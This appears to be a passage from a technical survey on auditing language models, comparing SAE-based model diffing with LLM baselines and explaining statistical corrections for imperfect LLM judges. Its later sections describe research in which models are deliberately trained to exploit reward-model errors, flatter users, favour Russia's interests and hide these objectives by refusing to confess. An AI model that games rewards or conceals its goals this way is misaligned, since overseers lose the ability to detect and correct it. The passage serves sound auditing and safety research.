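A baseline is only informative if someone has tried to make it work well. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved the language-model baseline and compared it with a modified version of Jiang and colleagues' SAE method. Neel Nanda worked on both papers, so this isn't simply a dispute between rival groups.

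In the improved baseline, a language model lists the differences between two replies to each of 1,000 prompts. The pipeline replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up in the same cluster. The language model turns each cluster into one hypothesis, and the pipeline drops clusters in which neither chatbot accounts for at least 65% of the differences. In the improved SAE method, the reader model sees each prompt along with the reply, because "Yes, you should do it" means little without the question.

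Kempf and colleagues wanted to know whether the hypotheses generalise, are interesting and are at a useful level of abstraction. To measure generalisation, they gave an LLM judge 500 new pairs of replies without saying which chatbot was predicted to show each hypothesised behaviour more. For each pair, the judge picked the reply that showed the behaviour more, or picked neither. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of pairs on which the judge picked a reply, and its accuracy is the share of those picks that matched the prediction.

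They keep the two separate because the difference in frequency that Jiang and colleagues reported mixes them. In Kempf and colleagues' notation, the equivalent score is

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right chatbot scores 0.1, the same as one that appears in every pair but identifies the right chatbot only 55% of the time.

Three language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on interestingness and on abstraction. The next table shows some of the results for a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice.

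| Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Source | Accuracy | Frequency | Interestingness | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Gives much shorter replies | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Gives potentially harmful advice, often as an overconfident or simple solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 | 5.0 |
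| Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions | SAE | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |

Both methods found the harmful advice, but the language model's version of that finding has a combined score of only 0.034, while the finding about shorter replies scores 0.73. An average of such scores would therefore reward a tool for finding large differences in style, which makes Jiang and colleagues' advantage on bigger differences less impressive for audits.

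The interestingness ratings also have a problem. The language model's plain statement that the advice was harmful scored 2.67, while the SAE's two more roundabout versions each scored 4.33. The three hypotheses differ, but any of them would alarm an auditor. The raters may have responded to how detailed a hypothesis was rather than to how dangerous the behavior it described was.

Kempf and colleagues also tested the methods on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and on a model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Across the three comparisons, the methods' hypotheses were similar in accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but the language model's were consistently more abstract. For example, the language model reported that one Gemini version used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which chatbots use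 to draw tables.

Neither method found the assumption about gender, mainly because it rarely appeared in the replies. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were suited to revealing it, and even on those, judges found it in less than 7% of replies from either model. Kempf and colleagues point out that their measures cover only the hypotheses a method proposes, so they don't include the differences it misses.

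These three comparisons cast doubt on the claim that an SAE is generally better for this job, since an improved pipeline without one removed most of its advantage. They are too few to show that the methods are equally good. Other researchers are also developing rival methods. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) has a language model propose differences on some prompts and tests them blind on others. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to the next token. On models with hidden biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of those biases.

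### Searching examples without an SAE

Another alternative to SAEs is to store the activations an SAE would learn from and search them directly. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) describes an SAE as a "lossy database" because training compresses millions of activations into a fixed set of latents and loses some information. Its method, HARP, stores 26 million activations, each with its surrounding text, from about 3,900 documents.

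To explain an activation, a language-model agent retrieves the most similar stored activations and reads the texts they came from. If several texts are about music, for example, the agent averages their activations to get a "music" direction and subtracts the part of the original activation that lies along it. It then searches again with what is left. If music still dominates the results, the agent revises the direction. Otherwise, it moves on to the next concept.

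Balasubramanian and Feizi tried this on 200 bills and 200 Wikipedia passages from the collections that Movva and colleagues used. They averaged the activations over each passage and asked for its five main concepts. LLM judges scored how much of the passage the five concepts covered together and how important each one was. HARP's coverage was 1.9 times that of an agent using an SAE and 1.6 times that of an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

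This result counts against SAEs for finding concepts that nobody has named in advance, but HypotheSAEs does a different job. HARP described one passage at a time and had no outcome to predict. A tool could list the main subjects of a reply well and still miss a small habit that distinguishes thousands of replies by one chatbot from those of another. The SAE was also general-purpose, whereas Movva and colleagues trained theirs on the texts they were studying.

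HARP's original store contained very little legal text and no activations close to the bills' subjects, so the researchers added a small set of other legal documents. They regard being able to do this as an advantage of the method, since an SAE would need retraining. That's fair, but the addition helped HARP with the bills, and they didn't update the SAE in a similar way. HARP also takes more compute per question, because an agent has to run several searches each time.

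### Whether the SAE has to learn anything

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stay random, to test how much of an SAE's performance depends on what it has learned. One version freezes the decoder directions at their random starting values. Another lets them move but keeps their cosine similarity to those values at 0.8 or higher. A third freezes the encoder weights, which largely determine what activates each latent.

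In the main results, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for how well labels predicted activations, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs. For detecting concepts with single latents, the restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and the trained ones 0.72. For changing one fact in a model's output without changing others, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72.

The SAEs were less random than these figures suggest. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction rotate by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder was trained without this constraint. When the decoder was kept fixed, the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. The paper presents its results as a criticism of the usual measures, not as a judgment of SAEs.

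The paper doesn't test hypothesis generation, but researchers could apply the same control there by running HypotheSAEs with a restricted SAE and counting the confirmed hypotheses. This would take little time, since the whole procedure took 18 minutes on the speeches. If the restricted version did as well, its confirmed hypotheses would be just as useful to an auditor, even though they came from random directions. The results would then be due to the wide search, the labelling model and the held-out test, and there would be little reason to spend money on better SAEs.

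In the paper's artificial test, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered only 43%, although every SAE had as many latents as there were features. The features occurred at very different rates, and nearly all those that the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. This suggests a more serious problem for audits, because a tool that misses rare features may still produce an impressive list of common differences.

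### When true differences get in the way

Even a tool that finds only true differences can waste an auditor's time. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives an example from congressional speeches. Mentions of national parks help predict a speaker's party because some states have more public land than others, although the subject isn't especially partisan. The difference is real and would pass a test on held-out speeches, but it takes up a place on the list of differences the auditor has to review.

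Xu and colleagues measured the effect with two collections of bills that differed on six topics. They wanted to find the three differences in social policy, and made those topics rare in one collection and common in the other. At the greatest imbalance, choosing SAE latents by regression, as HypotheSAEs does, gave an F1 score of 0.23, the same as a random baseline. Asking a language model directly gave a score below 0.1.

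Their remedy is to compare bills on the same topic. The researcher supplies each bill's topic, and the method subtracts that topic's average from both the latents and the outcome. It also gives more weight to rare topics. The score rose to 0.53. On real speeches and maths lessons, experts found the hypotheses from such methods more useful than those proposed only by the ordinary regression.

An auditor could do the same by grouping prompts into medical, legal and coding questions before the search. Differences in opposite directions need another method, which Xu and colleagues also provide. For example, a new chatbot may be more cautious about medicine and less cautious about money, leaving its average caution unchanged. Both methods require the auditor to guess which groups matter, so they work best when the auditor has a rough idea of which groups differ but doesn't know how.

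### Scoring a list of hypotheses

These studies suggest six things to measure when comparing discovery tools, and each gives a tool some way to score well without being useful.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How to score well without being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Share confirmed | Hypotheses that pass on held-out replies, divided by all those listed | List trivial or obvious differences |
| Known differences recovered | True differences that the list names, divided by all that exist in the test | Offer vague hypotheses that earn half marks |
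| Novelty | One minus the best match with predictions made beforehand | Compare with poor predictions |
| Redundancy | Near-duplicates, divided by the number of hypotheses minus one | Fill the list with unrelated trivia |
| Specificity | Ratings of how narrow or broad each hypothesis is | Add details that don't matter |
| Cost | Money, computing and human time for each distinct confirmed hypothesis | Leave out training or checking |

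The share of hypotheses confirmed is the easiest measure to inflate. Suppose tool A lists 20 differences between an old chatbot and a new one, all about headings, tables, bullet points and length, and all 20 are confirmed. Tool B also lists 20, of which nine are confirmed, including that the new chatbot encourages people in debt to gamble. Tool A scores 100% and tool B 45%, but an auditor would rather have tool B's list, because the gambling finding is serious and the 11 failures only took time to test.

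Failed hypotheses still have a downside. Dell and Rambachan cite a pipeline that generated 3,296 candidates, of which only 13 survived correction for multiple testing. Capping the length of the list keeps tools from succeeding by volume alone. The baseline prompt in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) sets such a cap and asks for distinct hypotheses in order of likelihood, so evaluators can also compare just the top few.

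Measuring the share of known differences a tool recovers requires knowing the right answers, so researchers use labelled topics or models with planted behaviours, as in AuditBench. The result depends heavily on which differences they choose. Common topics favour tools that are good at finding common differences, so it would help to report separate scores for differences that appear in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of replies. Under the scoring rule with half marks, a tool whose hypotheses are all only "related" to the truth gets 0.5. Counting only exact matches would be harsh but clearer.

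Novelty is harder to define. Movva and colleagues asked whether a hypothesis adds predictive power to earlier findings, but a more precise version of something everyone knows can pass that test. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) measures surprise more directly. A language model examines a set of training data and predicts up to four behaviours that the data will cause. The surprise score is 0 if any prediction strongly matches what happens, 0.5 if the best match is partial, 0.8 if it is weak, and 1 if nothing matches. In an audit, the developer could write down the expected differences before the search begins. The predictions should come from somebody capable, because careless predictions would make almost any result look surprising.

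Redundancy and specificity mainly help clean up the list. An auditor should merge duplicates before counting confirmations, and split compound hypotheses. One of the SAE's hypotheses was that the financial model uses more pronouns referring back to earlier subjects and also promotes aggressive growth strategies. If a judge agrees, we don't know which half was right.

Cost figures are often incomplete. Movva and colleagues include the cost of training their SAE, but Jiang and colleagues report savings in language-model tokens, which don't cover the training of the SAE they used. Leaving out training makes sense for an auditor who can download the SAE, but not for a developer who would have to train one for a new model. The largest expense may be the hours people spend reading trivial hypotheses, such as those about punctuation.

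It is better to report the six separately, along with the hypotheses themselves. Combining the six into a total would cause the same problem as the combined score, in which a large trivial difference outweighs a small dangerous one.

### What the new standard changes

By this standard SAEs are competitive, though they mostly weren't at detecting known concepts. They clearly and cheaply beat the hypothesis generators of 2024, but the most carefully improved baseline roughly matched them, and retrieval was better at describing single passages. Anyone who accepts Peng and colleagues' argument that discovery is the right test for SAEs still has to show that SAEs do better at it than other methods.

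The language models in these comparisons, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also much weaker than those available now. Better models can read more replies at once and notice subtler differences, abilities that should mostly help the baselines. They should also write better labels for SAEs, so we can't tell from the existing results which method will gain more.

For an auditor, the more practical question is what an SAE adds to a good language-model search. On the financial model, only the language-model search found that replies had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68, while only the SAE method found the talk of aggressive growth. An auditor can run both, merge the lists and test the merged list once. Researchers could then measure an SAE by the number of distinct, confirmed hypotheses it contributes that the auditor would otherwise have missed. They should compare that number with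 what a second run of the language model would have added for the same money.

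## Measuring a hypothesis once it has been found

An auditor who has merged the lists from several tools still has only phrases, such as "praises the user's idea". Nobody can count a phrase until somebody has decided what falls under it. Suppose the new version of a chatbot seems to do this more than the old one, and the auditor wants to report how often it happens. (The chatbot and its figures are imaginary.)

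### Writing the definition

"Praises the user's idea" covers both good manners and flattery, but the auditor is only worried about flattery. A narrower definition might be "the reply calls the user's own idea, plan or work good without giving a reason specific to it". Most disagreements will be about borderline cases, so the auditor should also write down how to classify those.

| Reply | Does it count? | Rule |
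|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | No | A question isn't an idea, plan or piece of work |
| "Brilliant plan!", followed by three serious flaws | Yes | Later criticism doesn't cancel empty praise |
| "Nice work, all twelve tests now pass" | No | The praise has a specific reason |
| Praise after the user writes "please cheer me on" | Yes, but recorded separately | The user asked for it |

The auditor could easily have chosen the opposite of the second rule, and that might change the rate a lot. The auditor can find good borderline cases in the discovery set, especially among replies that activated the latent but don't fit the first draft of the definition. The definition has to stay fixed once the auditor opens the confirmation set.

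The final figure will describe replies that meet this definition, which doesn't quite match flattery. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, treat the true label of a text as the one that the agreed coding procedure would give it. An auditor who wants to claim that the figure measures flattery has to argue separately that the procedure captures the concept. They also note that coders often disagree because a text is ambiguous or because they interpret the instructions differently. Frequent disagreement is therefore a reason to rewrite the definition, and hiring more careful coders may not help.

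### Choosing an instrument

The auditor could measure empty praise with the latent itself, a trained probe, an LLM judge or human coders. The latent is already available, but its training fixed what it responds to, so the auditor can't make it follow the new definition. A probe can learn the definition from labelled examples and takes little compute to run, but it requires access to a model's activations. An LLM judge can read the definition and the borderline cases, and works on any text, so it is usually the most practical choice for a few thousand replies. Human coders are slow and expensive, but the auditor needs them to check whichever instrument measures most of the replies.

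An auditor who keeps the latent as the measure has to show label fidelity, because a label can look accurate but be much broader than what the latent detects. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* using Serbian, which has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet. A program can convert one to the other without losing anything, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in their letters.

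Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian through Gemma-3-27B. The test covered latents whose labels described a subject and that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. At the deepest of the four layers tested, these latents were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% of the same Serbian sentences in Cyrillic. One latent, labelled "Olympic athletes", was active on three versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but not on the Serbian version in Cyrillic.

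Suppose a chatbot mentions Olympic athletes in 10% of its English replies and 10% of its Serbian replies, which are written in Cyrillic. A latent that misses about 7% of the English mentions and 35% of the Serbian ones would be active on about 9.3% of the English replies and 6.5% of the Serbian ones, if it had no false alarms. An auditor who trusted the latent's label might wrongly report that the chatbot avoids the subject in Serbian.

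The gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller in practice. Karne chose latents that already responded to English and Russian, and checked only the last token of each sentence, so a latent that was active earlier in a Serbian sentence counted as a miss. The choice of latents doesn't explain the difference between the two alphabets, because it favoured neither. The problem also wasn't visible in the labels. When Karne checked a sample of them by hand, they mostly fitted the texts that activated the latents most strongly.

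Checking a label in both directions helps show whether it is too broad or too narrow. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of test. In one, a language model writes new texts from the label to see whether they activate the latent, and labels that are too broad do badly. In the other, the model matches the label to texts that are known to activate the latent, and labels that are too narrow do badly.

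Tian and colleagues generated passages to test latents. When they added the automatic label to the examples in the prompt, the new passages became less likely to activate the latent. They think some labels were too general. For an audit, the test texts should also cover every language and format in which the chatbot replies. Karne's latents would have looked much better in an English-only test.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

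Suppose the auditor chooses an LLM judge, and it flags 12% of the replies. Human coders label a sample of the same replies and find that the judge catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If p is the true rate, the flagged replies consist of 80% of the true cases plus 5% of the others:

0.12 = 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 9.3%

Out of 1,000 replies, about 93 contain empty praise. The judge flags 75 of those and 45 others, so the raw rate is 12%, compared with a true rate of about 9.3%. The judge misses about a fifth of the replies that contain empty praise, but most replies contain none, so even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than misses. With the same error rates, if the true rate were above 20%, the misses would outnumber the false alarms and the raw rate would be too low.

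Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect medical tests. It is the earlier equation for how often a latent is active, solved for p. If r is the share of true cases that the judge catches, f is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags, and q is the share of all replies that it flags, then

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

The auditor knows r and f only from a limited number of human labels, and the margin of error has to include that uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance as

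[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

Here n is the number of replies that only the judge has labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled replies that are and aren't true cases. Suppose n is 2,000 and the coders label another 200 randomly chosen replies, of which about 19 are true cases. The 95% margin is then about ±4.8 percentage points, compared with ±1.4 for an auditor who ignores the judge's errors. That auditor would report a range of 10.6% to 13.4%, which doesn't include the true rate. Having the judge label more replies would hardly narrow the ±4.8 margin, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

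*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, across 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. To get an interval for the corrected figure, the researchers repeatedly resampled whole papers, along with the judge's error rates, and recalculated the figure each time. An auditor could resample whole prompt templates in the same way.

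The correction can also give impossible answers. If the judge had flagged only 3% of the replies, the formula would give −2.7%. The false alarm rate might then be lower than the auditor thinks, or the behaviour might be too rare for this judge to measure.

A judge that misses most defects can make them look rarer than they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, gives the example of a judge that catches only 20% of defects. If it flags 10% of cases and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is 50% (10% divided by 20%). But if it flags nothing, rescaling its output can't recover the true rate.

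### Making better use of the human labels

The auditor could also ignore the judge and report the rate among the 200 replies that humans labelled. In this example the margin would be ±4.0 points, narrower than the ±4.8 from the correction. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. If a judge is equally accurate on true cases and other replies, that accuracy must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat human labels alone at any prevalence. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better, was accurate enough for the correction to have an advantage, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

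Throwing away the judge's labels is wasteful, however, because even a mediocre judge has some information about the replies that no human has read. Newer methods start from the human labels and use the judge to improve on them. A simple version of prediction-powered inference, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare with the classic correction, is

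estimate = H + w(J_rest − J_sample)

H is the rate humans find in their sample, J_sample is the judge's rate on the same sample, and J_rest is its rate on all the other replies. Suppose humans find empty praise in 11% of their 200 replies. The judge flags 14% of those 200 but 12% of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more empty praise than the other replies. With a weight w of 0.55, roughly the best value here, the estimate drops to 9.9%. The original method sets w to 1, while a later version chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise.

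Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, even the original version is more precise than the classic correction whenever the judge is imperfect. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as human labels. The classic correction gave 90% intervals between 76 and 96 percentage points wide, which are almost useless for estimating a win rate. The version with a tuned weight gave intervals of 27 to 30 points. An audit should usually get narrower intervals than these, because spotting a well-defined behaviour is easier than judging which reply people will prefer.

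The classic correction has the important advantage that it doesn't depend on how common true cases are in the calibration data. Suppose the auditor calibrated the judge on old stress-test replies, half of which contained empty praise. The judge would have flagged 42.5% of them, 7.5 points too few. Prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1 would add those 7.5 points to the 12% found in ordinary replies and report 19.5%, more than twice the true rate. The classic correction would still give 9.3%, because it uses only the judge's error rates on true cases and on other replies. Lee and colleagues choose it for this reason.

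Those error rates can change too. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified 74% of the lost comparisons against one opponent and 44% against another, though each figure comes from about 50 comparisons or fewer. It is safer to draw the human sample from the replies under study, which an auditor can nearly always do.

### How design-based supervised learning works

The auditor can do better still by choosing carefully which replies humans read. Egami and Stewart, two of the political scientists behind the split-sample procedure, helped develop a method that allows this, called design-based supervised learning (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023, *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*).

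The method has four steps.

1. Have the judge label every reply.
2. Give every reply a known chance of going to a human, and draw the sample. The chances can differ between replies but none can be zero.
3. Train a model to predict the human label from the judge's label and anything else that helps, such as the length of the reply. To predict a given reply, use a model that never saw that reply's human label.
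4. Calculate a pseudo-label for every reply, and use the pseudo-labels in the analysis.

For a reply that no human has read, the pseudo-label is just the prediction. For the others it is

prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

In the example, the judge labels 2,200 replies and flags 264. The auditor sends humans 60 of the flagged replies and 140 of the 1,936 others, so each flagged reply in the sample stands for 4.4 flagged replies. About 62% of flagged replies are true cases of empty praise, so the model predicts 0.62 for each. If the human finds empty praise in a sampled flagged reply, its pseudo-label is 0.62 + 0.38 × 4.4, or about 2.3. If not, it is 0.62 − 0.62 × 4.4, or about −2.1.

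These values make no sense for a single reply, but their average is right. If the model is wrong and only 50% of the flagged replies are true cases, the human labels in the sample will average 0.12 below the prediction, and the weights scale up this difference to correct for all 264 replies. The method therefore gives valid estimates in large samples even with a bad judge, although a good judge makes them more precise.

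The next table compares the approaches when humans label 200 of the 2,200 replies.

| Approach | Centre of the estimates | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 12.0% | ±1.4 points |
| Classic correction | 9.3% | ±4.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 9.3% | ±4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | 9.3% | ±3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 9.3% | ±3.1 points |
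| Design-based supervised learning, more flagged replies in the sample | 9.3% | ±2.7 points |

With human labels alone, the auditor would need about 450 to get a margin of ±2.7 points. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses a model to pick the texts whose human labels would help most. It treats prediction-powered inference as the special case in which every text is equally likely to be picked.

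If humans review only flagged replies, the auditor learns nothing about what the judge misses. Even when they also review 140 unflagged replies, as in this design, the estimate of missed cases depends on very little evidence. Only about three of those 140 will contain empty praise, and each stands for about 14 replies, so finding one more would raise the estimate by 0.6 points. For rarer behaviours, the estimate would depend on even fewer cases.

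Egami and colleagues tested their method on existing collections of labelled texts. On one about misinformation, a language model agreed with the human labels 78% of the time, but using its labels directly gave a prevalence that was off by 9 points. With 100 human labels, the new method removed this bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. On a collection about toxicity, the language model agreed with the human labels only 57% of the time, and using its labels reduced the typical error only from 5.0 points to 4.9. The language model was flan-ul2, which is far weaker than current models, so a current model should usually save more human work.

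The human labels may be wrong. Chew and Williams extend the method to a common arrangement in which two coders label each sampled text and an expert decides the final label for some of the texts. Texts on which the coders agree also need some chance of expert review, because both coders can share a misunderstanding, but auditors often send the expert only the disagreements. In experiments, the extension reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels.

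### When the judge's errors differ between groups

An accurate judge can still make a difference appear where none exists if its errors are related to what the researcher is comparing. In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, a regression using labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Suppose both versions of the chatbot give empty praise in 10% of replies, and the judge catches 80% of those replies for each version. The new version has a warmer tone, so the judge wrongly flags 8% of its other replies, compared with 2% for the old version. The measured rates would be 15.2% for the new version and 9.8% for the old one. The judge is more than 90% accurate on both, and judging more replies would only make the false difference look more certain.

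The auditor therefore needs human labels for replies from both versions, and the coders shouldn't know which version wrote each reply. The same precaution applies to any other comparison in the report, such as English versus Serbian or medical versus legal questions. Checking each group separately also shows where the judge fails, which readers need to know. In the example, the auditor could report that 9.3% of replies met the definition, with a 95% interval from 6.6% to 12.0%, that the judge missed a fifth of cases, and that the coders checked only English.

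### Why activation patterns don't determine effects

Suppose the auditor also finds a latent in the chatbot's own activations that is much more active on replies with empty praise. This correlation does not show that the latent produces the praise, or that switching it off would stop it. Measuring how often a behaviour occurs and what it occurs with does not establish what would happen if somebody changed the model.

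Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activation patterns alone don't generally determine the effect of an intervention. For example, suppose that on every natural prompt, two numbers inside a model, a and b, are equal to each other and to the output. The model might calculate its output as b, as 5a − 4b or as 2b − a, and we couldn't tell which from any set of natural prompts. But raising a alone by one would leave the output unchanged in the first case, raise it by five in the second and lower it by one in the third.

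Real activations leave similar gaps. In Guo and colleagues' data, nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the directions in which the activations had varied. This is partly because they analysed prompts in groups of at most 11, and the activations from 11 prompts can vary in at most ten directions. More prompts would fill some of the gaps, but an intervention could still produce activations that ordinary text never does.

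An auditor with full access to the model doesn't have to guess, because the model's gradient shows how sensitive the output is to each activation. Write Δ for the change that an intervention makes to the activations and ∇F for the gradient of the output. The predicted effect, which Guo and colleagues call the intervention's attribution, is the average over prompts of

Δ · ∇F

One backward pass per prompt, the calculation used to train neural networks, is enough to estimate how intervening on a latent changes the model's output. The usual alternative is to regress the output on the latent's activation and use the slope. Guo and colleagues show that the two estimates can differ for three reasons: the output may respond nonlinearly to the activation, the intervention may change parts of the activations that the regression leaves out, and the size of the change may vary with the model's sensitivity.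 For example, a regression that uses only the last token predicts no effect from removing a latent that is active only on earlier tokens.

They compared these predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, using eleven tasks such as naming capital cities and adding numbers. They selected latents with 7,063 prompts and measured the effects with a separate 1,755, which gives the same protection as a confirmation set.

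When Guo and colleagues removed single latents, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. The regression did so in 17–35%. These figures exclude removals that had no effect. Predictions of zero counted as disagreements, so the regression's score of below 50% doesn't mean that it usually pointed the wrong way. Many latents had a clear effect but were never active on the last token.

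In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent most strongly associated with the answers in this task barely changed that probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this removal changed the activations much less. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their main results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

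The gradient is reliable only for fairly small changes. For most latents, its prediction was off by more than half of the actual effect when the latent was steered at five times its highest observed activation. The tasks also had short, known answers, so the gradient may be less accurate for behaviour spread over a long reply. An auditor who wants to claim that removing a latent stops empty praise should therefore remove it and measure the praise again with the same definition and judge. Even if the praise stops, other parts of the model may also contribute to it.

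None of this is possible with latents from a separate reader model. Changing the reader's activations can't affect a chatbot that has already written its replies, so auditors can use these latents to suggest and measure hypotheses, but not to show what happens inside the chatbot.

### Measuring what a text does to its readers

An auditor may also want to know whether empty praise changes how users respond, for example by making them trust bad advice more. Comparing users who received praise with users who didn't won't show whether it does, because people with better plans may get more praise and also have better reasons to be confident.

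In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) propose generating the texts for an experiment by steering an SAE latent. One of their datasets contains public comments from Californian council meetings, scored for civility. They find latents that distinguish civil from uncivil comments, choose those that seem relevant, and have a language model write responses with each latent turned up by different amounts. Researchers could then randomly assign these texts to people.

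Random assignment makes the people comparable, but the texts may still differ in more than one way. Steering a chatbot towards praise might also shorten its replies, and users might respond to the length. Researchers can't isolate the effect of praise by using the text's embedding to control for everything else, because the embedding also contains the praise. Once they control for it, they have no texts left that differ in praise but are otherwise alike.

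Feldman and colleagues therefore remove the treatment from the embedding first. They predict each of its numbers from whether the text has a high or low level of the steered feature, subtract the prediction, and control for what is left. They prove that the remaining bias is at most

2Lδ

where δ is how much the other features of the texts still differ between the two groups after the adjustment, and L is how strongly the outcome depends on those features. The bound is useful for seeing what could go wrong, but an auditor won't usually know either number.

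Feldman and colleagues tested the method on 607,500 generated texts from three datasets. Adjusting the embeddings produced much less error than using them unchanged. However, they simulated the outcomes with a known effect rather than collecting them from readers. They also generated those outcomes from the adjusted embeddings that their method uses as controls, which should favour it. The results support the statistical adjustment, but they don't show that steering can isolate something like praise well enough for a real experiment.

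### Matching claims to evidence

The same latent can be good evidence for one claim about a model and poor evidence for another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Tempting but insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| This pattern is worth investigating | A latent, topic or language-model summary that suggests it | None, since the claim is so modest |
| This latent detects empty praise | Human labels for texts with and without it, in every language and format the audit covers | A label that fits the strongest activations |
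| Empty praise occurs in 9.3% of replies | A written definition, a random sample of replies, human labels for a sample drawn with known chances, and an interval | The share of replies that a judge flags |
| The new version praises more than the old one | Fresh replies from both versions, with human labels for both | High average accuracy of the judge |
| The new training method increases praise | Several training runs with each method | Thousands of replies from one run of each |
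| This latent contributes to the praise | An intervention on the target model, at the strength claimed, using prompts that played no part in choosing the latent | A strong correlation between the latent and the praise |
| Praise makes users trust bad advice | Random assignment of users to texts, with other differences between the texts removed or adjusted for | A comparison of users who happened to receive praise with those who didn't |

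## Tests on models with planted behaviours

All of these checks start from an existing hypothesis. To judge how well a tool produces new hypotheses, researchers have to know what it should have found, and nobody knows that about an ordinary model. So they deliberately train a fault into a model, then ask auditors who don't know what it is to investigate.

If researchers plant a behaviour in a model, such as flattering its users, and an auditor doesn't report it, they know the auditor missed it. They can also run the same audit with and without a tool and attribute any difference in the results to the tool. Such tests are useful in the argument over SAEs because Peng and colleagues' defence of SAEs is weakest on omissions.

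### The hidden-objectives game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues turned this idea into a game. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. A reward model is a network that stands in for human raters during training, and its scores contain errors that a language model can learn to exploit. Some of the training documents described reward models that score recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

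Four teams looked for anything worrying in the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it, and three of them identified the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes successful teams as inspecting active SAE latents, but SAEs were only one of several techniques, including searching the training data and getting the model to write the user's side of a conversation.

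So SAEs helped people find something that nobody had told them to look for. But the game can't show how much the SAEs added, because the teams that had them also had the training data, and there was only one target model. The researchers couldn't repeat the game with the same participants, who by then knew the answer.

Anthropic avoided the last problem by using investigator agents, language models that run an audit by themselves. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), one agent found seven of the ten behaviours planted in test models.

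### How AuditBench works

With AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made these tests large enough to compare tools. It contains 56 target models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

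Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using a milder method for one model in each pair and a stronger one for the other.

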